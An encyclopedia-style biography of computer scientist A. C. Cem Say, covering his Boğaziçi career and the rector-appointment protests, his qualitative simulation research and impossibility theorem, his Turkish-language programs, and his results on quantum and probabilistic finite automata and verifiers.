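# A. C. Cem Say: computer scientist and Turkish-language writer on artificial intelligence

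## Education and university career

Ahmet Celal Cem Say (born 14 March 1966) is a Turkish computer scientist from Ankara who studied at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul and then taught there for more than thirty years. He first worked on qualitative reasoning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that uses facts such as "rising" or "above zero", rather than exact numbers, to predict or explain how a system behaves. In the late 2000s he turned to the theory of computation, particularly what machines with very little memory can do, including machines that keep part of that memory in quantum states. He also explains science and AI to Turkish readers in popular books and a weekly column for the newspaper *Oksijen*.

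### Degrees and posts

The CV on Say's Boğaziçi home page is the best source for the dates of his career. It is also rather jokey. He gives his birthday as Pi Day and his Erdős number (the number of co-authorships separating a researcher from the mathematician Paul Erdős) as "at most 3".

He finished the TED Ankara high school in 1983 with a scholarship from TÜBİTAK, the state agency that funds research in Turkey. He earned a B.S. in computer engineering at Boğaziçi University in 1987 and, on a second TÜBİTAK scholarship, a Ph.D. in the same subject there in 1992. He also won scholarships to the language schools of the University of Vienna and the Italian Institute of Culture. He lists seven languages, including Azeri, which he says all Turks understand.

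His doctoral thesis, *Qualitative System Identification*, dealt with how a program can infer a model of a system from its behaviour. It was the first thesis of the department's Ph.D. programme. According to Say's entry in an online encyclopedia, which cites the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of doctoral supervisors, his supervisor was Selahattin Kuru, then a member of the department. Their publications are consistent with this. Say and Kuru presented a paper with the same title as the thesis at a conference in Zürich in September 1991, a year before Say took the degree, and published a long journal version in 1996.

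Say joined the staff of Boğaziçi University as a research assistant in 1987, before he had his doctorate, and held the post until 1992. During that time he wrote his first book, *Standard C Programming*, with M. Ufuk Çağlayan and Fedon Kadifeli. The university's press published it in 1989, and Kadifeli later translated it into Turkish. Say became an assistant professor at Boğaziçi in 1992, an associate professor in 1996 and a full professor in 2003.

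In 1995 Say attended the Turkish Army's school of communications, electronics and information systems, and until 1996 he served as a software officer for supply services at the Navy's inventory control centre. This was presumably his compulsory military service. According to the dates on his CV, he remained an assistant professor throughout. He also says that people have "seen" him at Işık, Galatasaray and Bilgi, three other universities in Istanbul, but gives no dates or titles.

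### Teaching and collaborators

Say lists twelve courses that he has taught. They range from introductory programming, Java and discrete structures (logic, sets and graphs) to quantum algorithms and complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They also include artificial intelligence and natural language processing. Two of the courses, one on qualitative reasoning and one on probabilistic and quantum finite automata, draw on his own research. A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input with a fixed amount of memory, however long the input is, and the probabilistic and quantum kinds add coin tosses or quantum states.

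Boğaziçi University's departmental page *A. C. Cem Say* lists him as coordinator of the minor degree and of student exchanges, and as adviser to incoming transfer students. He also appears on the site of the university's cognitive science programme. He helped edit the proceedings of the second (1993) and eighth (1999) annual Turkish symposia on AI and neural networks.

His publication list, *A. Journal Papers*, contains 41 journal articles from 1993 to January 2026, and his co-authors vary by subject. Kuru co-wrote the first three, published between 1993 and 1997. Say then wrote six articles alone, five on qualitative reasoning and one on a program for arithmetic problems in Turkish. H. Levent Akın, a colleague in the department, co-wrote a 2003 paper with him on the limits of qualitative simulation. Boğaziçi University's *Faculty Members* lists both Kuru and Akın as former staff. Three younger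 co-authors, Tolga Könik, A. Kutsi Nircan and Özgür Yılmaz, worked with Say on his last qualitative journal papers, the latest of which appeared in 2006.

Say wrote his next journal article, a 2009 paper on quantum automata, with Abuzer Yakaryılmaz. Their partnership became the most productive of his career. Yakaryılmaz co-wrote 18 of the 21 journal articles that Say published from 2009 to 2019. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian pioneer of computation with randomness, co-wrote two of the early ones with them.

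Ryan O'Donnell, a complexity theorist, was a part-time member of the department at Boğaziçi for a while. He and Say wrote two papers, in 2014 and 2018, on what computers could do if they were able to send a few bits back in time. Between those two, they wrote a paper on estimating entropy with Cafer Caferov and Barış Kaya.

Much of Say's other joint work has been with students. Gökalp Demirci worked with Say and Yakaryılmaz on machines that judge a debate between two parties. Özlem Salehi's papers, several of them written with the Italian mathematician Flavio D'Alessandro, are about automata that store a vector or a matrix alongside their fixed memory. M. Utkan Gezer, the main co-author since 2022, works with Say on verifiers, which are machines that check someone else's proof that an input has a certain property.

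Say's article on time limits for small quantum machines, published in *Theoretical Computer Science* in January 2026, was his first single-author journal paper since 2003. In another solo paper, *Subexponential-Time Quantum Advantage beyond Double-Logarithmic Space* (2026), he thanks Gezer for help with the typesetting and declares that he used Refine, Gemini and ChatGPT to get feedback on earlier drafts.

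### The dispute over appointed rectors

From 2021 Boğaziçi University, where Say had spent his adult life, was in open conflict with its administration over who chooses the rector, the head of a Turkish university. Staff used to vote on candidates, but in 2016 the government abolished these elections by decree and left the appointment to Turkey's president alone. Boğaziçi academics demonstrated on campus within days, and Professor Ayşe Buğra spoke for them, according to Turkish Minute's *Boğaziçi University academics call for annulment of decree canceling rector elections*.

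In early January 2021, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appointed Melih Bulu as rector of Boğaziçi University. A few days later, thousands of students gathered in front of the university, where riot police had blocked the main gate. MERIP's *Boğaziçi Resists Authoritarian Control of the Academy in Turkey* (2021) attributes the strong reaction to the university's standing as one of the few in the country that had kept a little autonomy.

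The academics protested almost every day by standing in front of the rector's office with their backs to it, and they refused to take instructions from Bulu, according to Duvar English's *Boğaziçi University academics probed after appointed rector's complaint*. When the university opened a disciplinary investigation against students who had written "trustee" (the protesters' word for an administrator imposed from above) on the building, the academics began putting up a sign with the same word.

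Say took part in the staff protest. The evidence is his Twitter post of 16 July 2021, which the news site Bianet translated. Erdoğan had dismissed Bulu the day before, and the acting rector, Naci İnci, had just dismissed Can Candan, a documentary filmmaker who taught at the university and had filmed the protest for six months. Say wrote that Candan's "guilt" was photographing "our standing in front of the Rectorate everyday", and ended with the protesters' slogan, "We don't accept, we don't give up." His use of "our" places him among those who stood there, but the post doesn't show how often he came or whether he helped organise the protest.

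İnci gave different reasons for the dismissal. He wrote to Candan that his term as a lecturer had ended on 15 July, that he had not applied for reappointment, and that he taught only six of the twelve weekly hours the law requires. İnci also cited a disciplinary investigation, opened while Bulu was rector, into posts that allegedly insulted university administrators. Candan replied that İnci had not consulted his department or faculty.

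In August 2021 Erdoğan made İnci rector, although polls within the university had shown high disapproval of him. That December, Duvar English reported that prosecutors were investigating 16 academics after a complaint from İnci. He wanted them punished for turning their backs and for the "trustee" sign. The administration argued that they had broken the Misdemeanor Law and the law on demonstrations and public meetings. Duvar English did not name the academics, so its report does not show whether Say was among them.

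In January 2022, three elected deans who had taken part in the protests lost their posts. According to Duvar English's *Boğaziçi University’s appointed rector fires three elected deans*, İnci said the Council of Higher Education, the state body that oversees universities, had removed them after disciplinary investigations into how they had done their jobs. İnci also said the university would keep up its academic quality.

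The staff also went to court. In July 2021 they challenged the appointment of Hakan Nedim Malkoç, an outsider whom Bulu's administration had brought in as secretary general. According to Bianet, an Istanbul administrative court unanimously suspended the appointment, calling its unlawfulness "obvious", and the university then removed Malkoç from the post. The staff also challenged the new law faculty, but the Council of State, Turkey's highest administrative court, refused by a majority to suspend the decision to set it up. Bianet reported that İnci had made this ruling public two days before the court pronounced it.

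Neither side gave way. On 18 July 2023 the academics held their 626th vigil, in what they counted as the 133rd week of the protest, an average of nearly one vigil per working day. By the time Duvar English published *Turkey’s Boğaziçi University Rectorate dismisses academic Can Candan for third time* that same month, the university had dismissed Candan again despite court rulings in his favour.

The Constitutional Court annulled the earlier rule on the appointments, but the new text of the higher education law again gives the president alone the power to appoint rectors. Bilim Akademisi (2026), Turkey's Science Academy, notes that the European Commission called this worrying for university autonomy.

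In 2026 the dispute reached Say's own department. The Council of Higher Education dismissed Tuna Tuğcu, who had taught computer engineering at Boğaziçi for 22 years, from public service. Bianet's *Tuna Tuğcu kamu görevinden çıkarıldı* (2026) traces his troubles to 2022, when he revealed a breach of the personal data of more than 60,000 people connected with the university. The council made its decision on 5 February, and Tuğcu learned of it in May. He said the council had ignored an official medical report explaining why he could not appear to defend himself. His friends have since protested outside the computer engineering building.

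### The move to Kadir Has University

Say left Boğaziçi in 2026 and is now a full-time professor of computer engineering at Kadir Has University, also in Istanbul. The only source for this is his online encyclopedia entry, which gives neither the month of the move nor a reason for it. Tuğcu's dismissal the same year is not evidence of why Say left.

The same entry is also the only source that mentions "legal battles" between Say and the Boğaziçi administration, and it gives no case, court or outcome. Say may have been a plaintiff in one of the staff's joint lawsuits, but Bianet's report on the Malkoç case identifies the plaintiffs only as academics of the university. İnci's published explanations concern Candan and the deans and do not give the administration's side of any dispute with Say.

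Boğaziçi's web pages and Say's CV still list him as a full-time professor there. This is weak evidence against the move, since the department's staff list still includes Tuğcu too.

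## Research on qualitative reasoning and Turkish-language programs

Qualitative reasoning was Say's main subject until 2006. An engineer may know that water drains faster from a fuller tank without knowing the exact formula needed to write a differential equation. Qualitative simulation uses such incomplete knowledge to list the ways the system might behave. Almost all of Say's work in the field builds on QSIM, an algorithm for this task by the American computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers.

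### How QSIM simulates a tank

In *Qualitative Simulation*, Kuipers (2001) gives each variable an ordered list of landmarks, which are names for values that matter, such as zero or "full". At any moment the variable is either at a landmark or between two neighbouring ones, and it is rising, steady or falling. Time alternates between instants when something changes and the intervals between them.

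Constraints link the variables. One variable can be the sum or product of two others, the negative of another, or another's rate of change (its derivative). A variable can also be constant. The most characteristic constraint, M+, requires only that one variable increase with another, so it covers infinitely many formulas. M− requires that one decrease as the other increases.

Say (1998), in *Improved Infinity Filtering in Qualitative Simulation*, models a tank with four constraints:

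- The inflow is constant.
- The outflow increases with the amount of water, and is zero when the tank is empty.
- The net flow is the derivative of the amount.
- The net flow and the outflow add up to the inflow.

Say deliberately left out overflow. Adding a landmark "full" for the brim, and a rule that the tank overflows if the water is still rising when it reaches that level, restores it.

If the tank starts empty, the outflow is zero, so the constant inflow makes the net flow positive and the amount rises. During the first interval, the amount is between zero and full, and the outflow rises with it, so the net flow falls but remains positive.

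To find the next state, QSIM lists the values that each variable could take without a jump. The amount of water has four: below the brim and rising, below the brim and steady, at the brim and rising, or at the brim and steady. The outflow and the net flow have four each and the inflow has one, which makes 64 combinations. QSIM then deletes those that break a constraint. For example, the amount can't keep rising once the net flow is zero, and the net flow can't hold steady while the outflow rises. Four combinations remain, one of which repeats the present state. The other three are the predictions: the water settles below the brim, settles exactly at the brim, or overflows.

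QSIM has to keep all three outcomes because the same four constraints fit tanks that end in each of them. With an inflow of 5 litres a minute and an outflow per minute of 0.1 times the amount in the tank, the flows balance at 50 litres, and after *t* minutes the tank holds 50(1 − e^(−t/10)) litres. The water settles 10 litres below the brim if the capacity is 60 litres, and at the brim if it is 50. A 40-litre tank is full after about 16 minutes and overflows, because 5 litres a minute are still coming in and only 4 are leaving.

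Kuipers proved that QSIM never omits a real behaviour, because it generates every possible next value and deletes only what it can show to be inconsistent. This makes it useful for checking designs. If no prediction includes an overflow, no tank that fits the model will overflow.

### Working back from behaviour to model

Say's doctoral thesis, *Qualitative system identification* (1992), presented QSI, an algorithm that reverses qualitative simulation. It takes a description of a system's behaviour and derives a QSIM model that would produce it. Say and Kuru's algorithm uses no information about what the variables represent, so it treats a record of water levels exactly like a record of blood sugar.

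*Learning Qualitative Differential Equation models* (Pang and Coghill, 2010) describes QSI as a loop, which the 60-litre tank can illustrate. Suppose someone has recorded only the amount and the outflow. Both start at zero and rise until they level off, the amount at 50 litres and the outflow at 5 litres a minute. QSI receives these end values as landmarks, without the numbers.

QSI first combines the recorded variables with the available types of constraint in every possible way, then discards any constraint that a recorded state contradicts. For example, it discards "the outflow is the derivative of the amount" because the amount is rising at the start while the outflow is zero, but it keeps "the outflow increases with the amount".

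QSI then tests the model's depth by running it through a slightly modified version of QSIM and checking whether it produces behaviours that are not in the record. A model that does so is too "shallow". This model is too shallow because nothing in it stops the water from rising past the balance point or from reversing and falling.

QSI then adds hidden variables, defining each through variables it already has, for instance as the derivative of one or the sum of two. It also assumes a behaviour for each new variable, constant where possible and otherwise with as few changes of direction as possible. In the tank, the derivative of the amount must be positive while the water rises and zero once it settles, so the simplest behaviour that fits is an uninterrupted fall.

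Another round of constraint testing shows that this new variable decreases as the amount increases and reaches zero at the balance point. The enlarged model produces only the recorded behaviour, so the loop can stop. QSI has in effect identified the net flow, but not the inflow, which isn't needed to model this record.

QSI also corrects constraints with mismatched units before it returns a model. On the U-tube, a standard test case of two tanks joined by a thin channel, it produced constraints that add an amount of water to a rate of flow. It fixes such a constraint by inserting a variable that rises and falls with one of the original variables but has the right units.

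Pang and Coghill call QSI "state-of-the-art". Unlike GENMODEL, an earlier program, it can add hidden variables. Its weakness is that it needs a correct and complete record, and may otherwise return a wrong model. This could happen if the record of the tank stopped after ten minutes, when the tank held about 32 litres and the water was still rising. QSI also accepts only qualitative states, so somebody has to translate the measurements first. Pang and Coghill consider its handling of noise unfinished, although Say and Murat Işık had presented a paper on a noise filter for QSI in 1995. Trying every combination of variables also takes a lot of computation, so QSI has reduced search modes.

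The thesis also contains an algorithm for "postdiction", which works out what could have led to the present state. Say thought it promising for diagnosis, where the fault occurred in the past.

### Spurious behaviours and the filters against them

All three of QSIM's predictions for the tank are genuine, but some of its predictions for other systems are not. In *The Limits of Qualitative Simulation*, Kuipers warned that because simulators of this kind check the constraints only locally, they can predict spurious behaviours, which no system fitting the model could show. Yılmaz and Say (2006), in *Causes of Ineradicable Spurious Predictions in Qualitative Simulation*, recall his example of a weight on a frictionless spring. QSIM predicted swings that grow in some periods and shrink in others, which the conservation of energy rules out.

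Because of spurious behaviours, an engineer who finds a disaster among the predictions can't tell whether the design or the simulation is at fault. De Jong (2004), in *Qualitative simulation and related approaches for the analysis of dynamic systems*, names spurious behaviours as one of two problems that seriously compromised the use of these methods in science and engineering.

Showing that a prediction is spurious requires a proof that it contradicts the model. Yılmaz and Say point out that this proof can serve as the specification of a new filter, which then deletes every behaviour that breaks the same law. Say found several classes of spurious behaviour in this way, along with a method for removing each.

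Say's thesis contains an early improvement to the QSIM algorithm. QSIM records which landmark values two variables reach at the same moment, such as the balance values of amount and outflow. The original version recorded these only as exact points, so it failed to rule out some impossible behaviours. Say's version also allows intervals, which removes some of the wrong predictions without increasing the algorithm's overall complexity.

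The L'Hôpital filter, published in 1998, deals with spurious behaviours that arose because QSIM didn't explicitly enforce l'Hôpital's rule. This rule of calculus says that if the top and bottom of a fraction both go to zero, and the ratio of their rates of change has a limit, the fraction has the same limit.

Suppose the tank starts empty and is filled with brine containing 2 grams of salt per litre of water. Concentration times water equals salt, but both amounts are zero at the start, so any finite concentration satisfies the equation. The signs of the rates of change show only that the concentration is positive, so a simulator that used signs alone could start with water saltier than the incoming brine. L'Hôpital's rule gives the starting concentration as the rate at which salt enters divided by the rate at which water enters. If these are 10 grams and 5 litres a minute, the concentration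 starts at 2 grams per litre.

Another of Say's filters detects changes that take infinite time to complete. For a ball thrown into the air and slowed by friction, standard QSIM predicts that the ball could land before, just as, or after it reaches its terminal velocity. Only the first is possible, because the ball keeps approaching its terminal velocity without ever reaching it. The filter checks whether a rate of change dies away like this and, if so, marks the end point as infinitely far off. A ball that hits the ground at infinite time contradicts the model, so the other two outcomes are ruled out. For the tank without a brim, the filter correctly shows that the water needs infinite time to settle.

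However, a filter must not delete real behaviours, and Say found that one of QSIM's own filters did. In his example, someone pulls a small rock straight up near a lamppost, and the rock's shadow moves away along the ground. When the rock is level with the lamp, the shadow is infinitely far away. This is the only possible behaviour, but QSIM deleted it and reported the model as inconsistent. The error came from QSIM's table for multiplying signs, which gave zero for zero times anything, including an infinite rate of change. Say weakened the filter to allow such cases.

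Later filters needed more advanced mathematics. Könik and Say showed in 2003 that a model can contain hidden information about the relative lengths of its time intervals, so a simulator has to check that these lengths are consistent. In the same year, Say showed that a model can also determine the exact numerical values of some landmarks. To avoid every spurious prediction, a simulator would have to compare any two numbers from a very rich set.

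### The impossibility theorem

In his 2001 article, Kuipers speculated that there "may well be a Gödel-like incompleteness theorem" behind the spurious predictions. Two years later, Say and Akın proved such a theorem, showing that no program using QSIM's vocabulary for its input and output can be both sound and complete. A simulator is sound if its output includes every real behaviour of every system that fits the model, and complete if every behaviour in its output belongs to at least one such system.

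They did this by showing that such a program would solve Hilbert's tenth problem. In 1900, David Hilbert asked for a procedure that decides whether a given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no such procedure exists.

Yılmaz (2005), in *Computability-Theoretic Limitations of Qualitative Simulation*, a master's thesis that Say supervised, sets out the argument. It starts from the fact that a polynomial P(x₁, …, xₙ) is zero for some integers exactly when the following equation has a solution in real numbers:

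P(x₁, …, xₙ)² + sin²(πx₁) + … + sin²(πxₙ) = 0

Squares can't be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. The sine term sin(πx) is zero only when x is an integer. For x² − 4 = 0, x = 2 makes both terms zero. For x² − 2 = 0, the square root of 2 makes the first term zero, but the squared sine term is then about 0.93.

The next task is to write this equation in QSIM's vocabulary, which can express exact numbers even though it seems to have none. If A × B = A and A is not zero, then B must be 1, and additions give the other integers. Derivative and multiplication constraints can force one variable to be the arctangent of another. The arctangent approaches π/2 as its argument goes to infinity, and QSIM allows infinite landmarks, so this yields π.

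The sine takes more work to represent. Say and Akın represented its inverse, the arcsine, which covers only half a wave. They then joined the half waves with operating regions, which QSIM uses to switch from one set of constraints to another when a trigger occurs.

The model then leaves the unknowns x₁ to xₙ open and sets the whole sum to zero, and the simulator runs from 2ⁿ starting states that cover the possible cases. If the polynomial has an integer solution, at least one of these states is consistent, and a sound simulator must accept it. If there is no integer solution, every starting state contradicts the model, and a complete simulator must reject them all. A simulator that is both sound and complete could therefore be used to decide Hilbert's question for any polynomial, which is impossible.

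The theorem applies to every possible qualitative simulator, so adding filters cannot remove every spurious behaviour. In some cases no procedure can tell whether a behaviour is spurious, and a sound simulator has to print it in case it is genuine. Yılmaz and Say call such predictions ineradicable.

### Weaker vocabularies

The theorem left open the possibility that a simulator with a more limited vocabulary, unable to express Hilbert's problem, could be both sound and complete. Such a simulator would still have to be useful. A program that couldn't distinguish negative numbers from other numbers might be sound and complete, but it would be useless because it would always answer that everything is possible.

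Yılmaz and Say tried several restrictions, and the problem survived all of these:

| Constraints allowed | Further restriction | Problem the simulator would solve |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, constancy | None | Halting problem |
| Addition, multiplication, constancy | Exact starting values, no negative numbers | Halting problem |
| Addition, derivative, constancy | No jumps in value or direction when the region changes | Halting problem |
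| Addition, multiplication, derivative, constancy | A single operating region | Hilbert's tenth problem |

The halting problem is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop, and no procedure can solve it for every program. Yılmaz and Say used very simple programs built from three instructions: add one to a stored number, set it to zero, or jump to another instruction if two stored numbers are equal. They gave each instruction its own operating region. In the basic construction, a clock variable rises from 0 to 1 and then triggers the move to the next region. When the instruction is to add one, the variable for the stored number rises along with the clock.

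The simulation therefore carries out the program step by step. Yılmaz and Say then added a variable that is fixed at 1, but the region for the end of the program requires it to be 0. If the program stops, the model is inconsistent and a sound and complete simulator would have to reject it at the outset, so such a simulator could be used to determine which programs stop.

Constraints can't be switched on and off in the proof for a single region, so it relies on when sine waves reach zero. sin(*t*) first returns to zero at *t* = π, and sin(x*t*) is also zero then only if x is an integer. Yılmaz and Say square the waves for all the unknowns, add them up and divide by sin(*t*). If any unknown is not an integer, the fraction becomes infinite at *t* = π, which is not allowed in the model. If they are all integers, it takes the form 0/0, and l'Hôpital's rule gives zero.

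None of the four vocabularies includes M+ or M−, the constraints that make a model qualitative. The problem comes from ordinary arithmetic, and it also affects simulators that add some numerical information to a qualitative model.

The problem matters little in everyday use. Yılmaz and Say note that nobody with a model as precise as the ones in their proofs would choose a qualitative simulator. The spurious predictions that annoy users are the kind a better filter could remove, and Yılmaz and Say still considered such filters worth building.

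In a 2007 workshop paper, *Provably Spurious Qualitative Simulation Predictions That Just Won’t Go Away*, Taşdemir and Say showed that no single sound simulator can remove every prediction that someone can prove to be spurious.

### Programs for Turkish

Say also wrote programs that handle Turkish. His CV lists two from 1993: a crossword generator written with İlan Berker and a program that plays *Bir Kelime – Bir İşlem*, a word and number game. In 1994 he gave a talk on programs that "understand" Turkish (the quotation marks are in the title).

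The Turkish ELIZA, which he wrote with Çiğdem Aytekin and Erkut Akçok, also dates from 1994. The original ELIZA, written by Joseph Weizenbaum at MIT in the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in the user's input and turning the user's words into a reply. In English this often means swapping one word for another, such as "my" for "your". Turkish puts this information in suffixes, so a Turkish version has to change parts of words, such as turning *annem* ("my mother") into *annen* ("your mother"). The vowel in the suffix also depends on the word, as in *okulum* ("my school").

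Say's 2001 article, *Understanding arithmetic problems in Turkish*, is his only journal paper on language. In such a problem, Ali might have five apples and give two to Ayşe, and the reader has to work out that they need to subtract. In 2004 he and F. Canan Pembe presented a system that used linguistic knowledge to search Turkish texts.

These programs date from a period when researchers built a separate system for each task. Today a single language model can both converse in Turkish and solve arithmetic word problems. It splits words into fragments and learns the patterns of Turkish suffixes from large amounts of text, without hand-written grammar rules. To solve a word problem, it can write out the steps or write a short program to do the calculation.

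## Research on computers with very little memory

Most of Say's papers since 2009 are about what a machine can do with almost no memory. His 2003 impossibility theorem was about what no program can do, however much memory it has.

### Finite automata, coins and qubits

A finite automaton's fixed memory is its current state, which can change with each symbol it reads. Two states are enough to check whether a string contains an even number of a's. But no finite automaton can check whether a string consists of some a's followed by equally many b's, because it would have to count the a's, and the count can outgrow any fixed memory. The problems that finite automata can solve are called regular. A "two-way" automaton, whose head can move back and forth, solves exactly the same problems.

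A probabilistic automaton also tosses coins, and its answer has a small probability of being wrong. Freivalds, who later became Say's co-author, found one that solves the a's-and-b's problem, but it takes exponential time. Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer then proved that no probabilistic machine with so little memory can solve a non-regular problem in polynomial time.

A quantum automaton can do this. Say mostly uses a version due to Andris Ambainis and John Watrous, a two-way automaton with a fixed-size quantum register. At each step, the current state and the scanned symbol select an operation on the register. If the operation is a measurement, its outcome helps determine the next state and head movement. For the a's-and-b's problem, the automaton rotates a qubit by a fixed angle for every a and back by the same angle for every b. The angle is an irrational fraction of a full turn, so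 the qubit ends where it started only if the counts are equal. A measurement detects a mismatch with a small probability, and repeating the scan raises the probability of detection.

This is a proved quantum advantage, which is rare. Quantum computers can factor large numbers quickly, but nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't. In *Time hierarchies for sublogarithmic-space quantum computation*, Say (2025) gives such unconditional results and the small size of present quantum hardware as reasons for studying small memories. These automata are an imperfect fit for that hardware because they need very precise control of their few qubits, as Say and Gezer (2025) acknowledge in *Unconditional Proofs of Quantumness Between Small-Space Machines*.

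### A three-state quantum register

An early result concerns verifiers, which check proofs from a prover that has unlimited computing power and may lie. In *NP has log-space verifiers with fixed-size public quantum registers*, Yakaryılmaz and Say (2011) used as the verifier a two-way finite automaton whose only source of randomness is a quantum register with three basis states. The prover sees every measurement outcome immediately, so the verifier has no private information.

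This machine can check solutions to the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. The prover points out which numbers to add. The target and the sum can be arbitrarily large, so the verifier can't store them in its states. It stores them in the register's amplitudes, the numbers whose squares give the probabilities of measurement outcomes.

The first amplitude serves as the unit. As the verifier reads the target in binary, each digit doubles the second amplitude relative to the first, and a 1 also adds one unit. The target 101 therefore produces 1, 2 and finally 5. The verifier builds up each number in the list in the third amplitude in the same way, then subtracts it from the second amplitude if the prover has selected it. At the end, the second amplitude holds the difference between the target and the sum of the selected numbers.

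The verifier takes a long time because each step also shrinks the amplitudes to a third of their size, and the lost probability goes to outcomes that send the verifier back to the start. A pass over an input of *n* symbols ends in acceptance with probability 3^(−2n−2), and in rejection with 9 times that probability multiplied by the square of the difference.

Suppose the list contains 2 and 3. If the target is 5 and the prover selects both numbers, the difference is zero, so the verifier never rejects and eventually accepts. If the target is 6, the closest sum is 5. The verifier is then nine times as likely to reject as to accept, and it wrongly accepts with probability at most 1/10. Further repetition can reduce this probability. Checking a correct proof takes about 31 billion passes on average, even though these inputs are only ten symbols long.

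Subset-sum is NP-complete, which means that every problem in NP (those whose solutions an ordinary computer can check in polynomial time) can be translated into it. The translation needs logarithmic memory, so a verifier with that much memory and the same three-state register can check every problem in NP. Anne Condon had shown that verifiers with the same amount of memory, but with ordinary public coins instead of the register, can check exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The register therefore adds power if P and NP differ, which nearly all experts believe but nobody has proved.

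### Time loops and the energy cost of forgetting

The subset-sum verifier discards all but the rare passes that reach a decision. A computer that could send a single bit back in time would get the same effect without the wait. In the physicist David Deutsch's model of time travel, the bit must have the same probability distribution when it enters the loop as when it comes out. For example, a program that always flips the bit meets this condition if 0 and 1 each have probability 1/2.

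A program can replace the bit with its answer when a rare event of probability *p* occurs, and otherwise leave the bit alone. If *a* is the probability that the answer is 1 given the rare event, and *q* is the probability that the bit is 1, then consistency requires *q* = (1 − *p*)*q* + *pa*. This gives *q* = *a*, so the bit is 1 with the same probability as if the rare event were certain to happen.

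In a 2014 paper, O'Donnell and Say showed that a time loop carrying logarithmically many ordinary bits is no more powerful than a loop carrying one. Their 2018 paper, *The Weakness of CTC Qubits and the Power of Approximate Counting*, extended this result to qubits by showing that a polynomial-time quantum computer gains no more from logarithmically many time-travelling qubits than from one ordinary bit. The proof assumes Deutsch's model but no unproved claim about complexity.

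Between 2022 and 2024, Say and co-authors studied the energy that finite automata must use. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A computer with enough memory can avoid this by keeping a record of its steps, but an automaton that reads its input once has nowhere to keep one. For example, an automaton that checks whether a string contains the letter *a* moves to the state "seen" whenever it reads an *a*, regardless of its previous state, so it loses the information about which state it was in.

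Say and his co-authors proved that quantum automata that never err do no better than classical ones on the largest loss any single step requires. For some problems, however, a quantum automaton that may err can work with smaller losses.

### Checking a proof with one head

Say's best result on classical verifiers concerns NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with working memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. Such a machine can make guesses, and it accepts an input if at least one series of guesses leads to acceptance. One such problem is deciding whether a network of one-way streets has a route from one junction to another. The machine guesses the route one street at a time and needs to store only the current junction.

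In *Finite state verifiers with constant randomness* (2011; journal version 2014), Say and Yakaryılmaz proved that NL is also exactly the class of problems for which a finite automaton can verify "yes" answers with a constant number of coin tosses. The number may depend on the problem but not on the length of the input.

The proof starts by replacing memory with heads. On an input of *n* symbols, a head's position is a number no greater than *n* + 1, which takes about log *n* bits to write down. A few heads can therefore substitute for a logarithmic amount of memory, and in 1972 Juris Hartmanis showed that nondeterministic finite automata with several heads solve exactly the problems in NL.

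Suppose the automaton for some problem has four heads. The verifier has only one, so the prover's written proof lists, for every step of an accepting run, the symbol under each of the four heads and the guess to make next. The verifier secretly tosses two coins to pick one of the four heads with equal probability, and moves its own head as that one would move. It rejects if a symbol listed for that head differs from the one it scans, but it does not check the symbols listed for the other three.

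If the right answer is "yes", an honest proof always passes. If it is "no", the automaton has no accepting run, so any proof that leads to acceptance must contain a false reading. The run is genuine up to the first false reading, and the verifier's head is where the selected head would be. The verifier therefore detects this false reading with probability at least 1/4.

A false proof can pass this check with probability 3/4. The verifier therefore requires ten copies of the run, one after another, and tosses two new coins for each. The probability that a false proof passes all ten checks is at most (3/4)¹⁰, or about 0.056. This takes 20 coin tosses, however long the input is. Seventeen rounds reduce the probability to below 1%.

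The verifier's coin flips have to be private, because a prover who knew which head the verifier was following could lie about another one. Say and Yakaryılmaz showed that finite-state verifiers with a constant number of public coins can handle only regular problems. A single private coin doesn't help either, because any error would then have probability at least 1/2.

The other half of the theorem is that these verifiers can't verify languages outside NL, even with logarithmic memory and a two-way conversation with the prover. A verifier that tosses 20 coins amounts to 2²⁰, or about a million, deterministic machines, one for each series of outcomes. A nondeterministic machine with logarithmic memory can guess the conversations, simulate all the machines side by side and check whether a majority accept. It must also check that any two machines that have sent the same messages so far receive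 the same reply, because the prover couldn't tell them apart. The number of machines doesn't grow with the input, so the memory stays logarithmic.

### Verifiers that never stop

The 0.056 figure covers only wrong acceptance. A dishonest prover can also try to keep the verifier running forever. Repetition doesn't help against this, because a verifier stuck in the first round never reaches the second.

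*Constant-Space, Constant-Randomness Verifiers with Arbitrarily Small Error* (Gezer and Say, 2020) gives an example of how a false proof can keep a verifier running forever. A two-headed automaton checks whether a string consists of some 0's followed by the same number of 1's. The first head stays on the first 0 while the second moves to the first 1. Both then move right together, and the string passes if the first head reaches the 1's just as the second reaches the end. Suppose that the verifier follows the first head, and the proof reports 0 for both heads at every step, forever. The verifier reads a 0 under its own head, which matches the proof, so it keeps running without the second head ever being reported at a 1. If it had followed the second head, it would soon have read a symbol other than 0.

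With four heads, a prover may be able to trap the verifier in an endless run with probability 3/4, however many rounds the verifier plans. Say and Yakaryılmaz distinguish a "weak" definition of error, which ignores endless runs on false inputs, from a "strong" one, which counts them as errors. The 0.056 figure holds under the weak definition.

They also found a partial remedy, in which the verifier rejects at the start with probability 3/8 and otherwise runs a single round. It accepts a correct proof with probability only 5/8. It rejects a false one with probability at least 3/8 + 5/8 × 1/4 = 17/32, so its strong error is at most 15/32, or about 0.47. This is just under 1/2, which is enough for the theorem but of little practical use.

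In a 2022 journal paper, Gezer and Say made the strong error as low as desired for part of NL. They call a head "safe" if a verifier that follows it can't be trapped, whatever the prover claims about the other heads. In the example, the second head is safe and the first is "risky". Their verifier seldom follows a risky head. If it follows the first head with probability 1/128, which takes seven coin tosses, the prover can trap it with at most that probability, or about 0.8%. Lies about the first head are then harder to catch, so it takes about 590 rounds to bring the probability of wrong acceptance below 1%. Those rounds use more than 4,000 coin tosses, which is still a constant number.

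The method works if the automaton has at least one safe head. Gezer and Say proved that the problems such automata can solve are exactly those that multihead automata can solve in linear time. A linear-time automaton can be given a safe head by adding one that moves steadily to the right as a timer. Conversely, an automaton with a safe head can never return to the same state with that head in the same place, so it must stop within a number of steps proportional to the input's length.

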